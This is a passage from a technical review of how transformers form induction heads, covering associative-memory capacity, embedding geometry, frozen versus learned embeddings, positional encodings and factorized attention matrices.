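The memory is safe at the sizes that Bietti and colleagues used. It fails at the sizes of GPT-2 small, where about 19 wrong tokens would typically score above 1. It is safe again for the larger model, because $d^2$ is 28 times as large as in GPT-2 small while the vocabulary is only about 2.5 times as large.

The largest of $N$ Gaussian scores is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations above zero, so for large $N$ an equal-weight memory works while $N$ is below about $d^2 / (2 \ln N)$. At $d = 768$, this limit is about 29,000 pairs.

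### Why trained weights do better than equal ones

Equal weights are a poor choice when the vectors overlap, because the equal-weight formula doesn't correct the errors that overlaps cause. Gradient descent does. For example, if accumulated overlaps make "Tokyo" outscore "Paris" for the input "France", it repeatedly subtracts the France–Tokyo outer product from the matrix until the error is small.

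When $N \le d$, training can remove the interference completely, because random vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so for any table of scores there is a matrix that produces it exactly. The trigger task meets this condition, with 65 characters in 128 dimensions.

When there are more tokens than dimensions, the matrix can't give exact scores for every pair, but it can still rank the right partner first for many inputs. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026), a theorem by Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025) roughly implies that a layer with $d$-dimensional frozen embeddings and at least $d^2$ free parameters can store about $d^2$ associations. Capacity therefore grows with the number of parameters. A single matrix of width 768 has about 590,000 entries, or about 12 for each token in GPT-2's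 vocabulary, so the failure in the table comes from using equal weights, and trained weights would probably avoid it.

Bietti and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by training only the induction head's output matrix. Recall rose faster in higher dimensions, and $d = 128$ was enough to learn within a few iterations if they tuned the learning rate. Without tuning, narrow models learned even more slowly. They attribute the faster learning in higher dimensions to a better-conditioned convex problem, which lets gradient descent take a more direct path to the minimum.

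A second experiment used batches of 8,192 tokens to estimate what a single gradient step would store. A few batches were enough to give useful associations, and wider embeddings again helped. Both experiments used a vocabulary of 65 characters, so they mostly show how dimension affects the speed of learning and don't test whether a matrix can hold a vocabulary many times larger than its width.

### How far real embeddings are from orthogonal

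The usual measure of overlap is *cosine similarity*, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For random vectors in $d$ dimensions, it averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) calculates cosine similarity for all pairs of input embeddings in 13 older models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), which proposes building token vectors from their spelling, gives averages for six newer models. The table shows these six averages alongside Luisto's figures for GPT-2.

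| Model | Width | Same table for input and output | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 7,168 | No | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | No | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2,880 | Yes | 0.05 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1,152 | Yes | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | Yes | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | Yes | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | Yes | 0.31 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 576 | Yes | 0.45 |

The two models with separate input and output embeddings come closest to orthogonality on average, but they are also the widest, so the table can't show which property is responsible.

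In GPT-2 small, the cosines between token embeddings have a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.054. Random vectors of the same width would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.036. Most of the departure from randomness therefore comes from a single component that all the token embeddings share.

An equal-weight memory would fail with this shared component, because every lookup would partly activate all 50,257 stored pairs. With random output vectors, the wrong scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.2, against a score of 1 for the right pair. Training can remove most of the problem. When the answers are equally frequent, the first gradient step cancels whatever all the inputs share, as it cancelled the random positions in the example of Bietti and colleagues. The noise would then be about 0.6 of the right score. That is still twice the figure for random vectors,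 but a matrix with trained strengths can correct much of it.

A few pairs can also be very similar even when the average is low. After subtracting the mean vector, *Kronecker Embeddings* finds that each token's nearest neighbours in all six models are largely the same word with different capitals, spaces or punctuation. "run" and "RUN" have a cosine of about 0.5, which for random vectors of width 2,048 would be more than 20 standard deviations from zero. DeepSeek-V3-Base shows the same clustering despite its average of 0.01. Near-orthogonality therefore describes randomly chosen tokens in a wide model fairly well, but not different spellings of the same word.

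### Facts stored in the embeddings

A bigger challenge to the theory is that trained embeddings can take over the storage itself. Noroozizadeh and colleagues distinguish two ways to memorize which items occur together. Write $\Phi(u)$ for the embedding of item $u$. In an *associative* memory, the embeddings are arbitrary and a matrix holds the pairs:

$$\text{score}(u, v) = \Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v), \qquad W = \sum_{(a,b)} \Phi(a)\, \Phi(b)^\top,$$

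where the sum runs over the pairs seen in training. In a *geometric* memory, the embeddings themselves hold the relations, and in the simplest case the score is just $\Phi(u)^\top \Phi(v)$. Two items then score highly if they are close to each other in the whole network of pairs, even if they never occurred together.

To tell the two apart, they used a *path-star graph*, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node. For example, one path runs from the centre through $a_1$ and $a_2$ to its end, $a_3$. The model memorizes every link between neighbouring nodes, in both directions. It also learns to name the path to some of the end nodes, and is then tested on end nodes whose full paths it has never seen.

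The hard step is the first, where the model must output $a_1$ given $a_3$. With a thousand paths, a guess would be right one time in a thousand. An associative memory would have to look up $a_2$ from $a_3$ and then $a_1$ from $a_2$ within one prediction. When the loss covers only the first step, training does not reward correct intermediate lookups. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the time needed to learn such a chain should grow exponentially with its length.

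Their transformers learned it anyway, reaching up to 100% accuracy in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. They were trained on all the links and on the first step for 75% of the paths, then tested on the remaining paths. Training had moved the embeddings of a path's first and last nodes closer to each other than to those of other paths, so the model could find $a_1$ by comparing $a_3$ with the nodes next to the centre. The same arrangement appeared in models trained only on the links.

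Freezing the embeddings separates storing links from following a chain of them. On small graphs, models with frozen embeddings and one trainable layer still memorized all the links, so lack of capacity didn't force the geometric solution. But with frozen embeddings, the models failed to learn the chain of lookups. Fixed vectors are enough for recalling separate pairs, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that the associative view explains the recall of unrelated facts.

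Associative memory can also form faster than geometric memory. On a small path-star graph, a wide model could store the links associatively in two gradient steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. For sparse graphs like these, the associative memory is at most about twice as complex as the geometric one, so models do not learn the geometry simply because it is more compact. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute the geometry to gradient descent's tendency to favour the graph's large-scale structure. They demonstrate this in a two-layer linear network, but why deeper models learn the geometry instead of an associative memory remains open.

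### The cost of frozen embeddings in fact recall

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measures how much learned embeddings save. Bietti, the first author of the 2023 theory, is a co-author. The task has 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, such as birthplace or occupation. For each relation, a random one-to-one table assigns an attribute to every subject. A one-layer transformer sees a subject and a relation and must output the attribute.

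With learned embeddings, the model memorized everything at every number of relations once its width was at least 128. In the control model, the input embeddings stayed frozen at their random starting values, but the output vectors were still trained. This model needed a width of at least 512 to memorize everything for 16 relations.

The difference between frozen and learned embeddings grows with the number of subjects. With eight relations, the smallest sufficient width $d$ grew logarithmically with the number of subjects when the embeddings were learned. When they were frozen, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects if the feed-forward layer had a fixed number of hidden units, and roughly with its square root if the layer had $4d$ hidden units. The layer has a number of weights proportional to $d$ in the first case and $8d^2$ weights in the second. In both cases, the number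 of weights needed with frozen embeddings therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, as the capacity theorem predicts.

Learned embeddings avoid this by moving the facts into the embedding table. A linear map could recover all of a subject's attributes from its trained vector almost perfectly, and the feed-forward layer only selected the attribute that matched the relation. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this by freezing the trained network and writing new random facts into the subjects' vectors. The network recalled a substantial share of the new facts, which would be impossible if its matrices held the original ones.

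The learned and frozen memories also make different mistakes. At a width of 48, the learned model was right 59% of the time, and 84% of its errors gave the correct subject's attribute for the wrong relation. A frozen model with similar accuracy made this mistake in 39% of its errors. With random guessing, the figure would be 0.4%.

The evidence from real language models is weaker because it is only correlational. In five pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps to predict facts about people from the vector at the end of the person's name. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was 0.44 at the input layer and 0.69 at the best later layer. Real models therefore seem to assemble much of this structure over several layers, as they must for names with several tokens.

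### Language models with fixed input vectors

Several groups have trained whole language models with frozen input embeddings. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) numbered 49,152 tokens in binary and repeated each 16-bit number 128 times to fill a width of 2,048. He trained four versions of a model with about 1.7 billion parameters with these codes as frozen input embeddings, and one with a learned table. An earlier paper, *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, 2026), made the same comparison with smaller models and three training runs for each type of input.

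*Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) compares learned and frozen random embeddings in a diffusion model, which generates text by gradually removing noise from token vectors.

| Model | Measure | Fixed input vectors | Learned input vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bochkov, 1.7 billion parameters | Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage | 42.3–44.5% | 47.7% |
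| Bochkov, about 0.5 billion parameters | Perplexity (lower is better) | 2.36 | 2.44 |
| Diffusion model, width 768 | Perplexity (lower is better) | 69.8 | 28.4 |

In the larger of Bochkov's experiments, the fixed codes performed a few percentage points worse. In the smaller one they did slightly better, but the difference of about 3% is less than the variation between runs of the same model. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) reports an experiment closer to the theory's assumption. A language model whose frozen token vectors came from images of random noise still learned, but much more slowly than one with trained embeddings.

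The diffusion model did far worse with frozen random vectors, but the reason may be specific to its design. It has to recover token vectors from noisy versions, so the distances between vectors directly affect the task. Making the random vectors exactly orthogonal barely helped, giving a perplexity of 64.9, while frozen vectors from a pretrained language model gave 52.7. The random vectors lacked useful structure, which making them more orthogonal couldn't add.

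Bochkov's codes are fixed but far from orthogonal. They span only 16 dimensions, and two codes that each have eight ones, four of them in the same positions, have a cosine of 0.5. The experiments therefore show that a language model can learn well without changing its input vectors, but they don't test the random vectors the theory assumes or examine induction heads. Even when the input table is frozen, the first layers of a deep model can turn the fixed codes into learned vectors before an induction head uses them. The simplified model has no first feed-forward layer that could do this.

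### What an induction head needs from its embeddings

Noroozizadeh and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues studied facts stored in weights, not induction heads. Embeddings can store only what stays the same across the training data. France's embedding can carry information about Paris because Paris is always the capital, but a trigger's successor changes between sequences, so no fixed vector can hold it. Trained embeddings could store some of the global bigrams that the feed-forward matrix otherwise stores, but they can't replace the induction head's search through the context.

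The head's matching step is also easier than recalling arbitrary pairs. It has to match each token with a remapped copy of itself, and the remapping is the same matrix $M = W_O^1 W_V^1$ for every token. Since $M$ is almost certainly invertible, the head could use $W_K^2 = M^{-1}$. The score between the current token $a$ and a position preceded by $b$ would then be

$$w_E(a)^\top M^{-1} M\, w_E(b) = w_E(a)^\top w_E(b).$$

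The inner product of two random token embeddings is about 1 if the tokens are the same. If they differ, it has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, regardless of vocabulary size. At the sizes of GPT-2 small, the standard deviation is 0.036 and the largest of 50,000 inner products with wrong tokens is about 0.15. The matching step is therefore reliable at these sizes, where an equal-weight memory for arbitrary pairs fails. Heads in trained models compare tokens in a lower-dimensional space than the full residual stream, which makes the overlaps between different tokens larger.

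In the simplified model, the input and output vectors of the output matrix $W_O^2$ are drawn independently, so they have no relation that would make the mapping easier. In a model that uses one embedding table for both, copying a token means matching a vector with a transformed version of itself.

An induction head could therefore match tokens in two ways, with a list of separately stored pairs or with one general rule for all tokens. Bietti and colleagues found signs of a list. When they trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on fixed triggers, its induction head responded only to those triggers, whereas training on random triggers made it respond to every repeated character. In the simplified model trained on random triggers, the stored pairs were weaker for some characters, apparently the capital letters, which are rarer in the data and so less often triggers. A general rule would treat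 all characters alike. But 65 characters fit easily into 128 dimensions, so this model has ample room for a list. In a model with 50,000 tokens, either solution could give perfect memory recall, so a high recall score would not show that the matrix had stored the pairs one by one.

Trained embeddings make the match less sharp but don't prevent it. Under the rule above, a wrong token's score is its inner product with the right token. If all the vectors have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.27, as in GPT-2 small, the right token's score is higher by 0.73 on average instead of 1, so scores must be about 1.4 times as large to focus the head's attention equally well. For "run" and "RUN", the gap falls to about 0.5, which makes the head more likely to attend to approximate matches. Training can adjust the key-query matrix to ignore directions that many tokens share, as long as the token vectors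 remain distinct.

The theory's account of learning is harder to defend than its account of the circuit when embeddings are trained, because it requires the vectors to stay fixed so that the outer products from different gradient steps add up to one term per pair. Associative storage can form within two steps, long before geometric storage, which suggests that fixed embeddings might be a reasonable approximation at the very start of training. Induction heads also form early in language models, but only after a great many steps, during which the embeddings can change considerably.

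Bietti and colleagues trained the embeddings in their more realistic variant, and recall developed much as it had with frozen embeddings. However, this variant used a vocabulary of only 65 characters, so the characters' vectors had plenty of room to stay distinct.

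## Random vectors for absolute positions

An induction head can match tokens only after the previous-token head has copied each token one step forward. To do this, the previous-token head must find the position just before the current one. In the simplified model, every position has its own frozen random vector, and the vectors for positions 11 and 12 are no more alike than those for 11 and 200. The first key matrix therefore has to learn each pair of adjacent positions separately.

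### One stored pair per position

The target memory for this matrix pairs each position vector with the one before it. A sequence of length $T$ needs $T-1$ pairs, or 255 in Bietti and colleagues' experiments. Learning that position 11 comes before 12 adds an outer product that barely affects the score between 199 and 200. If the training sequences end at position 128, the vector for position 129 never appears in the gradient, and the head can find the right predecessor of that position only by chance.

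Bietti and colleagues measured memory recall separately for positions below 64 and found that the matrix learned the pairs at these positions much faster than later ones. Even after training, the pairs at late positions were weaker, while the output matrix stored all its pairs at roughly equal strength.

Their explanation is that triggers usually first appear early. To predict the output token later on, the induction head needs only one earlier position marked with the trigger, and the position after the trigger's first occurrence is enough. If a trigger makes up 5% of the characters and occurs independently at each position, its first occurrence falls within the first 64 positions 96% of the time. For a trigger that makes up 1%, this happens 47% of the time. Most of the gradient therefore goes to early positions.

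The three-step theorem leads to the same conclusion. After one gradient step on $W_K^1$, the score between position $t$ and its predecessor is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{P(t_q = t-1)}{t},$$

where $t_q$ is the position of the first trigger. The numerator appears because the useful signal comes from the position right after the first trigger. The denominator appears because attention starts out uniform, so each of the $t$ available positions has only $1/t$ of it, and the gradient shrinks in proportion. If the first trigger were equally likely to be anywhere, position 200 would get one twentieth of the score of position 10. With the 5% trigger, even position 100 would get only about a thousandth.

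The matrix's limited capacity is a less likely cause. By the same calculation as for token embeddings, an equal-weight memory for 255 position pairs in 128 dimensions has a typical largest wrong score of about 0.5, compared with 1 for the right partner. That margin is smaller than for 65 characters, but this interference would affect early and late positions alike.

The weak late pairs cause few errors on typical sequences. An induction head at position 200 can still copy from position 12 if the trigger first appeared at position 11, and the model of Bietti and colleagues reached near-perfect accuracy. Wang and Sato point out that the weak pairs can cause problems when a trigger first appears after position 128. This happens in about 0.1% of sequences for a trigger that makes up 5% of tokens and in 28% for one that makes up 1%, but it causes errors only if the trigger then appears again.

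### Sinusoidal vectors and the shift matrix

The original transformer used *sinusoidal* position vectors, in which one step back is the same operation everywhere. Each vector consists of pairs of coordinates $(\sin \omega_j t, \cos \omega_j t)$, like the hands of several clocks running at different speeds $\omega_j$. Going back one position turns each hand by a fixed angle, so a single *shift matrix* $M$ satisfies $M p_t = p_{t-1}$ for every $t$. With $W_K^1 = \alpha M^\top$, the score from position $t$ to position $s$ is

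$$p_t^\top\, \alpha M^\top p_s = \alpha\, (M p_t)^\top p_s = \alpha\, p_{t-1}^\top p_s .$$

This is largest at $s = t-1$ and depends only on the distance between the two positions. Training has to raise only one number, $\alpha$, whereas with random vectors it had to learn $T-1$ separate pairs. In Musat and colleagues' low-dimensional account of training, $\alpha$ is the only first-layer coordinate that the induction head uses.

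The matrix is still an associative memory in the sense of the theory. Adding up the same outer products as before, now with sinusoidal vectors of length 1, gives approximately

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top \approx \frac{T}{d}\, M^\top,$$

because products of waves with different frequencies average out over many positions. (The slowest waves, which don't complete a cycle within the sequence, are an exception.) With random vectors, each outer product stays a separate entry in a list. With sinusoidal vectors, they merge into one relation, so an example at position 12 also strengthens the step back from position 200.

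Musat and colleagues changed the data as well as the encoding. They gave each block of tokens a random offset, as if it came from somewhere in a much longer text, which removes the training data's bias toward early positions. Their result therefore doesn't show how evenly a model with sinusoidal encodings would learn from the original trigger task, where the first triggers cluster near the start.

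Some language models, including GPT-2, learn their absolute position vectors instead. Training could arrange these vectors so that a single matrix shifts them all by the same number of positions, although the architecture doesn't require this. Vectors for positions beyond the training length get no useful gradient.

### Relative offsets

A *relative* encoding represents how far apart two positions are. In the version that Wang and Sato study, the key at position $s$, as seen from position $t$, is $w_E(z_s) + r_{s-t}$, where $r_{-1}$ is a frozen random vector meaning "one step back". Queries and values contain only token embeddings. If any character can be a trigger, the target memory for the previous-token head becomes

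$$W_K^1 = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_E(k)\, r_{-1}^\top .$$

The current character's embedding always gives a high score to the offset vector $r_{-1}$. The matrix stores 65 pairs, one for each distinct character in the Shakespeare text, regardless of sequence length.

Wang and Sato repeat the three-step argument with this encoding. Apart from smaller terms, the score between a character and $r_{-1}$ is proportional to

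$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P(t_q = t-1)}{t}.$$

These quantities also set the score at each position in the absolute model, but here they add up to one score for all positions. Early positions still supply most of the gradient, and late positions benefit from it.

The head now depends on tokens instead of positions. Wang and Sato note that it doesn't activate for a character that never appeared in training, because that character has no stored pair with $r_{-1}$. The absolute version avoids this problem because its position pairs work for any token. The relative version's weakness comes from the choice of query. If every query also contained the same constant vector $c$, the single pair $c\, r_{-1}^\top$ would cover all tokens and positions. Fittschen and colleagues' handwritten circuit includes a constant vector for a similar purpose.

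### Longer sequences than in training

Wang and Sato also compared the two encodings experimentally on the Shakespeare trigger task with five random triggers. The models had a width of 256, frozen embeddings and no feed-forward layer. They were trained for 1,000 iterations on sequences of 128 characters and tested on sequences of 256. Wang and Sato measured accuracy on predictions of the output token from its second occurrence onward. The previous-token score, which they describe both as attention and as memory recall, measures how well the first layer picks out the preceding position.

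| Encoding | Accuracy, first 128 positions | Accuracy, all 256 positions | Previous-token score, first 128 | Previous-token score, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 82.8% | 79.3% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Relative | 87.3% | 89.7% | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The accuracies for all 256 positions include the first half, so they understate the difference at new positions. If the predictions are split about evenly between the halves, accuracy in the second half was about 76% with the absolute encoding and 92% with the relative one. Still, the absolute model lost far less accuracy than expected from its previous-token score, presumably because most triggers had already appeared in the first half. The relative model probably improved because more earlier examples are available late in a sequence.

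The absolute model's attention to the previous token broke down after about position 100, well within the training length, so unseen positions are only part of its problem. In a separate experiment, Wang and Sato trained on sequences of 256 characters. The absolute model failed to store most of the pairs beyond position 128, while the relative model stored over 90% of its pairs. With longer training, the absolute model might have stored the missing pairs, since the theory predicts that the signal at late positions is weak but not absent.

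The two models also differ in more than the previous-token memory. In the absolute model, position vectors also enter the queries and values, and later matrices have to filter them out. Bietti and colleagues find such leftover positional terms in the second key matrix after its gradient step. The absence of this noise could explain some of the relative model's higher accuracy on the first 128 positions.

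A relative encoding doesn't guarantee good attention at any length either, because the score stays constant while the number of competing positions grows. The stored strength of 10 is ample at position 256, but at position 10,000 it gives the previous token only 69% of the attention. A head that works at twice its training length may therefore still fail at a hundred times that length.

### Previous-token heads with rotary encoding

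Most current language models use *rotary* encoding, usually called RoPE. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes it as the most common choice both for standard multi-head attention and for grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. It adds no position vector to the residual stream. Instead, it splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates pair $f$ at position $t$ by the angle $t\theta_f$. As *AdaRoPE* (2026) sets out, the frequencies are $\theta_f = b^{-2f/d}$, where $f$ starts at 0, $b$ is typically 10,000 and $d$ is here the width of the query and key. Writing $R_t$ for the whole rotation at position $t$, the score is

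$$(R_t q)^\top (R_s k) = q^\top R_{s-t}\, k .$$

Only the distance $s-t$ matters. Suppose a head has the same query $q$ at every position and the key $k = R_1 q$. Its score is then

$$\sum_f |q_f|^2 \cos\big((s-t+1)\,\theta_f\big),$$

where $q_f$ is the part of the query in pair $f$. At $s = t-1$ every cosine is 1, so this head finds the previous token from any position without storing a list of positions.

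How sharply it does so depends on the frequencies. In the fastest pair, $\theta_0$ is 1 radian, and moving to a neighbouring position lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.54. In a pair with $\theta_f = 0.01$, the cosine falls by only 0.00005, which hardly separates the previous token from its neighbours. But the fastest pair's cosine rises back to 0.9998 at 44 positions further back, so a precise head needs fast pairs to separate neighbours and other frequencies to rule out distant positions.

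Trained models contain heads of roughly this kind. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found that a first-layer previous-token head in Google's Gemma 7B relies mostly on the highest frequencies. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a less precise head, built from several low and middle frequencies, whose score peaks at the current and previous tokens and then drops quickly. Different combinations of frequencies can evidently produce similar attention patterns, so the weights of one such head can't be reliably inferred from those of another.

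These analyses examine heads that have already formed, so they don't establish how quickly the heads form or whether they form after the induction head's matching step. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026), which studies the diagonal attention patterns associated with RoPE, points out that the theory of induction heads has mostly left this encoding out.

*Round and Round We Go!* also proves that a head can't form a previous-token pattern without any position encoding. Extra layers can make the pattern possible. Wang and Sato construct a three-layer transformer whose first layer uses the start marker to compute each token's position as a number. In the second layer, every query is 1, the key at position $s$ is $C s$, and each position can attend only to earlier ones. The previous token then has the highest score by a margin of $C$, and with $C = 5$ it gets over 99% of the attention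 at any length. This shows that the circuit is possible, but not that training would produce it.

### Which findings depend on the encoding

The list of $T-1$ pairs, the slow learning of late positions and the breakdown beyond the training length all come from giving each position an unrelated vector, so we shouldn't expect them in a model with rotary encoding. Such a model also has no position vectors to test, so memory recall for the first key matrix can't be calculated in its original form.

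Two causes of the early-position effect remain. The first trigger in a sequence still tends to come early, and initially uniform attention still gives each earlier token less weight as the sequence grows. When all positions share the same step back, both causes affect how fast the whole head forms, but they no longer make it learn some positions later than others.

The third gradient step also works with relative offsets, since it still produces a previous-token head. But this isn't independent evidence for the learning order, because Wang and Sato impose the same order as the original proof.

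The encoding may also affect which induction circuit a model learns. The alternative circuit that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2 copies the position of an earlier occurrence and then moves one step forward. GPT-2 can do this easily because its residual stream contains position vectors from the start. A rotary model would first have to build a representation of position through attention. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) found that image models with rotary encoding do build one, and that specific heads in later layers can rebuild it when the early layers have no rotations. The position-copying circuit is therefore still possible with rotary encoding, but it takes more steps than a previous-token head.

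## Which matrices are trained, and in what order

The simplified model freezes the value matrices and the first output matrix as well as its vectors, and it merges each head's query and key matrices into one. The three-step theorem also assumes that the matrices of the induction circuit are trained one after another, although most of the experiments train them together.

Each restriction removes a different difficulty from the proof. Using a single key-query matrix makes the attention scores linear in the trained weights. Freezing the value matrices means that the vectors a key-query matrix has to pair don't change between steps. Training the matrices in stages makes each gradient depend only on matrices whose contents are already known.

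### A memory split between two matrices

An ordinary head trains $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately, and only their product affects the attention scores. Bietti and colleagues argue that such a product can hold the same memory as a single matrix. Let the intended memory be $W_* = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, and let the product be

$$W = \frac{d}{2d'}\, U V,$$

where $U$ has $d$ rows and $d'$ columns, $V$ has $d'$ rows and $d$ columns, and $d'$ is the width of the head. Both start at random values $U_0$ and $V_0$, with entries of variance $1/d$. One gradient step on each then gives roughly

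$$U = U_0 + \sum_i y_i\, (V_0 x_i)^\top, \qquad V = V_0 + \sum_i (U_0^\top y_i)\, x_i^\top .$$

These formulas follow from the chain rule. A change in $U$ affects the product only through $V$, so the gradient for $U$ is the gradient for the merged matrix multiplied by $V_0^\top$. $U$ therefore pairs $y_i$ with $V_0 x_i$, a short code for $x_i$ inside the head, whereas a merged matrix would pair $y_i$ with $x_i$ itself. Similarly, $V$ pairs $x_i$ with a short code for $y_i$.

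Multiplying $U$ by $V$ gives four terms. The table shows what each adds to the score $y_k^\top W x_l$ when the stored vectors are orthonormal.

| Term | Right pair ($k = l$) | Wrong pair ($k \neq l$) |
|---|---|---|
| Random start of $U$ × random start of $V$ | Noise | Noise |
| Pairs stored in $U$ × random start of $V$ | About ½ | Noise |
| Random start of $U$ × pairs stored in $V$ | About ½ | Noise |
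| Pairs stored in $U$ × pairs stored in $V$ | Noise | Noise |

The right pair scores about 1 in total. The second row is large because it is the inner product of $V_0 x_k$ with itself. The first and last rows are small because each is the inner product of a code for an $x$ with a code for a $y$, and these are unrelated random vectors.

The argument depends on the random starting values. The gradient for each of $U$ and $V$ has the other matrix as a factor, so if both start at zero, neither ever changes. A merged matrix can move away from zero, so the three-step theorem can start its key matrices there.

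### The cost of a narrow head

Each noise entry for a wrong pair has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{d'})$, and the four together have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d'}$. GPT-2 small has a residual stream of width 768 but heads of width 64, so the combined noise is 0.125 in a head, whereas it would be 0.036 at full width.

Random embeddings are not exactly orthonormal, so this noise comes on top of the interference between stored pairs. For $N$ pairs of equal strength, the standard deviation of a wrong score becomes about

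$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{d} + \frac{N}{d^2} + \frac{1}{d'}\left(1 + \frac{N}{2d}\right)^2}.$$

In the trigger task, with 65 characters and a width of 128, a 64-wide head raises the standard deviation of the wrong scores from 0.14 to 0.21. The largest wrong score typically rises from 0.33 to 0.50, so the lookup still works. At the sizes of GPT-2 small, the standard deviation rises from 0.30 to 4.2, and about 20,000 of the 50,257 tokens would score above 1. Almost all of this noise comes from the term in the last row of the table. Bietti and colleagues drop that term because it vanishes when the vectors are close enough to orthogonal, but it dominates when there are 65 stored pairs per dimension. A smaller gradient step would reduce the noise, but even the best step size leaves it about as large as the right score.

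A single training step therefore can't store an arbitrary list of 50,000 pairs in a narrow head. Further training could correct many of the errors, but a 64-wide product has only 98,304 trainable parameters, a sixth as many as the full matrix.

An induction head's task is easier, because it only has to match each token with a remapped copy of itself. A narrow head can do this by projecting both onto the same 64 dimensions and comparing the results. The inner product of two different tokens is then typically about 0.13 in size, and the largest among 50,000 is about 0.55, whereas the largest at full width is about 0.15. Only tokens in the context compete for attention, and among 1,000 different tokens the largest is about 0.4. The narrow head can still find the match, but it needs larger scores to focus as well as it would at full width, and it more easily attends to the wrong tokens when their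 projections are similar.

Copying goes through the same bottleneck. The value matrix reduces the attended token to 64 numbers before the output matrix writes them back, so the head raises the logits of both the attended token and other tokens with similar projections.

### How two factors learn together

The one-step argument shows that a product can hold the memory, but training takes many steps, and two factors trained together behave differently from one matrix. Write $G$ for the gradient that a merged matrix would receive. Leaving out the constant factor, small gradient steps change the product at the rate

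$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\left(U U^\top G + G\, V^\top V\right),$$

while a merged matrix would simply follow $-G$. How fast an association grows now depends on what the factors already contain.

Suppose training on a squared error should raise the strength $w$ of a single association to a target $s$. In a merged matrix, $dw/dt = s - w$, and starting from zero, $w$ reaches half its target after 0.69 units of time, whatever the target. If $w$ is instead the product of two equal factors, $dw/dt = 2w(s - w)$. Starting from 0.01, $w$ then reaches half its target after 2.3 units if $s = 1$ and after 3.9 units if $s = 0.5$. The product grows slowly at first and then speeds up, and strong associations form before weak ones.

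The stored outer products also change during training. After the first step, $V$ turns $x_i$ into a mixture of the codes for $x_i$ and $y_i$, so the next update to $U$ pairs $y_i$ with a different vector from before. Bietti and colleagues leave the effects of training such products to later work, but the circuit still formed in their more realistic variant, which trained every parameter.

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compare merged and separate matrices without tracking how the weights change during training. They study one attention layer that must output the preceding token at every position, as a previous-token head does. They start with the distribution over attention patterns that random weights would produce, then calculate which patterns become most probable given the training data. If the model's width is much greater than the sequence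 length, merged and separate matrices give the same starting distribution over attention patterns, although their distributions over weights differ. The same patterns would then become most probable in both cases.

Neither the simplified model nor GPT-2 small meets that condition. The simplified model is 128 wide and reads 256 characters, and GPT-2 small is 768 wide and reads up to 1,024 tokens. The result suggests that merging doesn't harm what a very wide model eventually learns, but it doesn't show how long learning takes.

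### What the frozen matrices do in the proof

In the simplified model, the previous-token head writes $w_1(a) = \Phi\, w_E(a)$, where $\Phi = W_O^1 W_V^1$ is frozen. If training also changed $\Phi$, $w_1(a)$ would change, and the pairs stored in the second key matrix would gradually stop matching the new $w_1(a)$.

Freezing has a cost, because the first layer can't learn to leave anything out. It remaps whatever it attends to, and early in training it attends to everything. Bietti and colleagues calculate that the first gradient step on $W_O^2$ consequently stores an unwanted set of pairs beside the intended ones. These make a position marked "preceded by a" raise the logit of "a", as well as that of the token actually at the position. Relative to an intended pair, an unwanted one has strength

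$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=t_o}^{T} \frac{1}{t}\right],$$

where $t_o$ is the position at which the output token first appears. If that is halfway through the sequence, $\tau$ is about 0.7. Bietti and colleagues expect the unwanted pairs to matter less once attention settles on the right positions.

The next two steps of the proof avoid the problem by design. In the step that trains $W_K^2$, the second layer's keys contain only the first layer's output, and its queries and values contain only the original token and position vectors. In the step that trains $W_K^1$, the first layer attends based on position and copies only tokens. The proof assumes this separation, though trained value matrices might learn a similar one.

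### Language models with frozen queries and keys

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, tested nearly the opposite restriction. They took Llama-style transformers with rotary position encoding, layer normalization and nonlinear feed-forward layers, froze all the query and key matrices at their random starting values, and trained everything else, including the embeddings and value matrices that the simplified model freezes.

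They compared this model with three others. They trained all the weights in the first, the standard model, and froze only the feed-forward layers in the second. The third, MixiT, replaced attention with fixed random mixing weights that don't depend on the tokens. Because MixiT can't use rotary encoding, it learned a vector for each position.

Two of the tasks require induction. In *retrieval*, the model reads up to 30 key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and must give its value. In *k-hop induction*, the model repeats the induction step up to 16 times. For example, starting from the last "a" in "adcada", the first hop gives "d", which followed the previous "a". The second hop gives "c", which followed the earlier "d". The k-hop models had five layers, and two layers were enough for retrieval.

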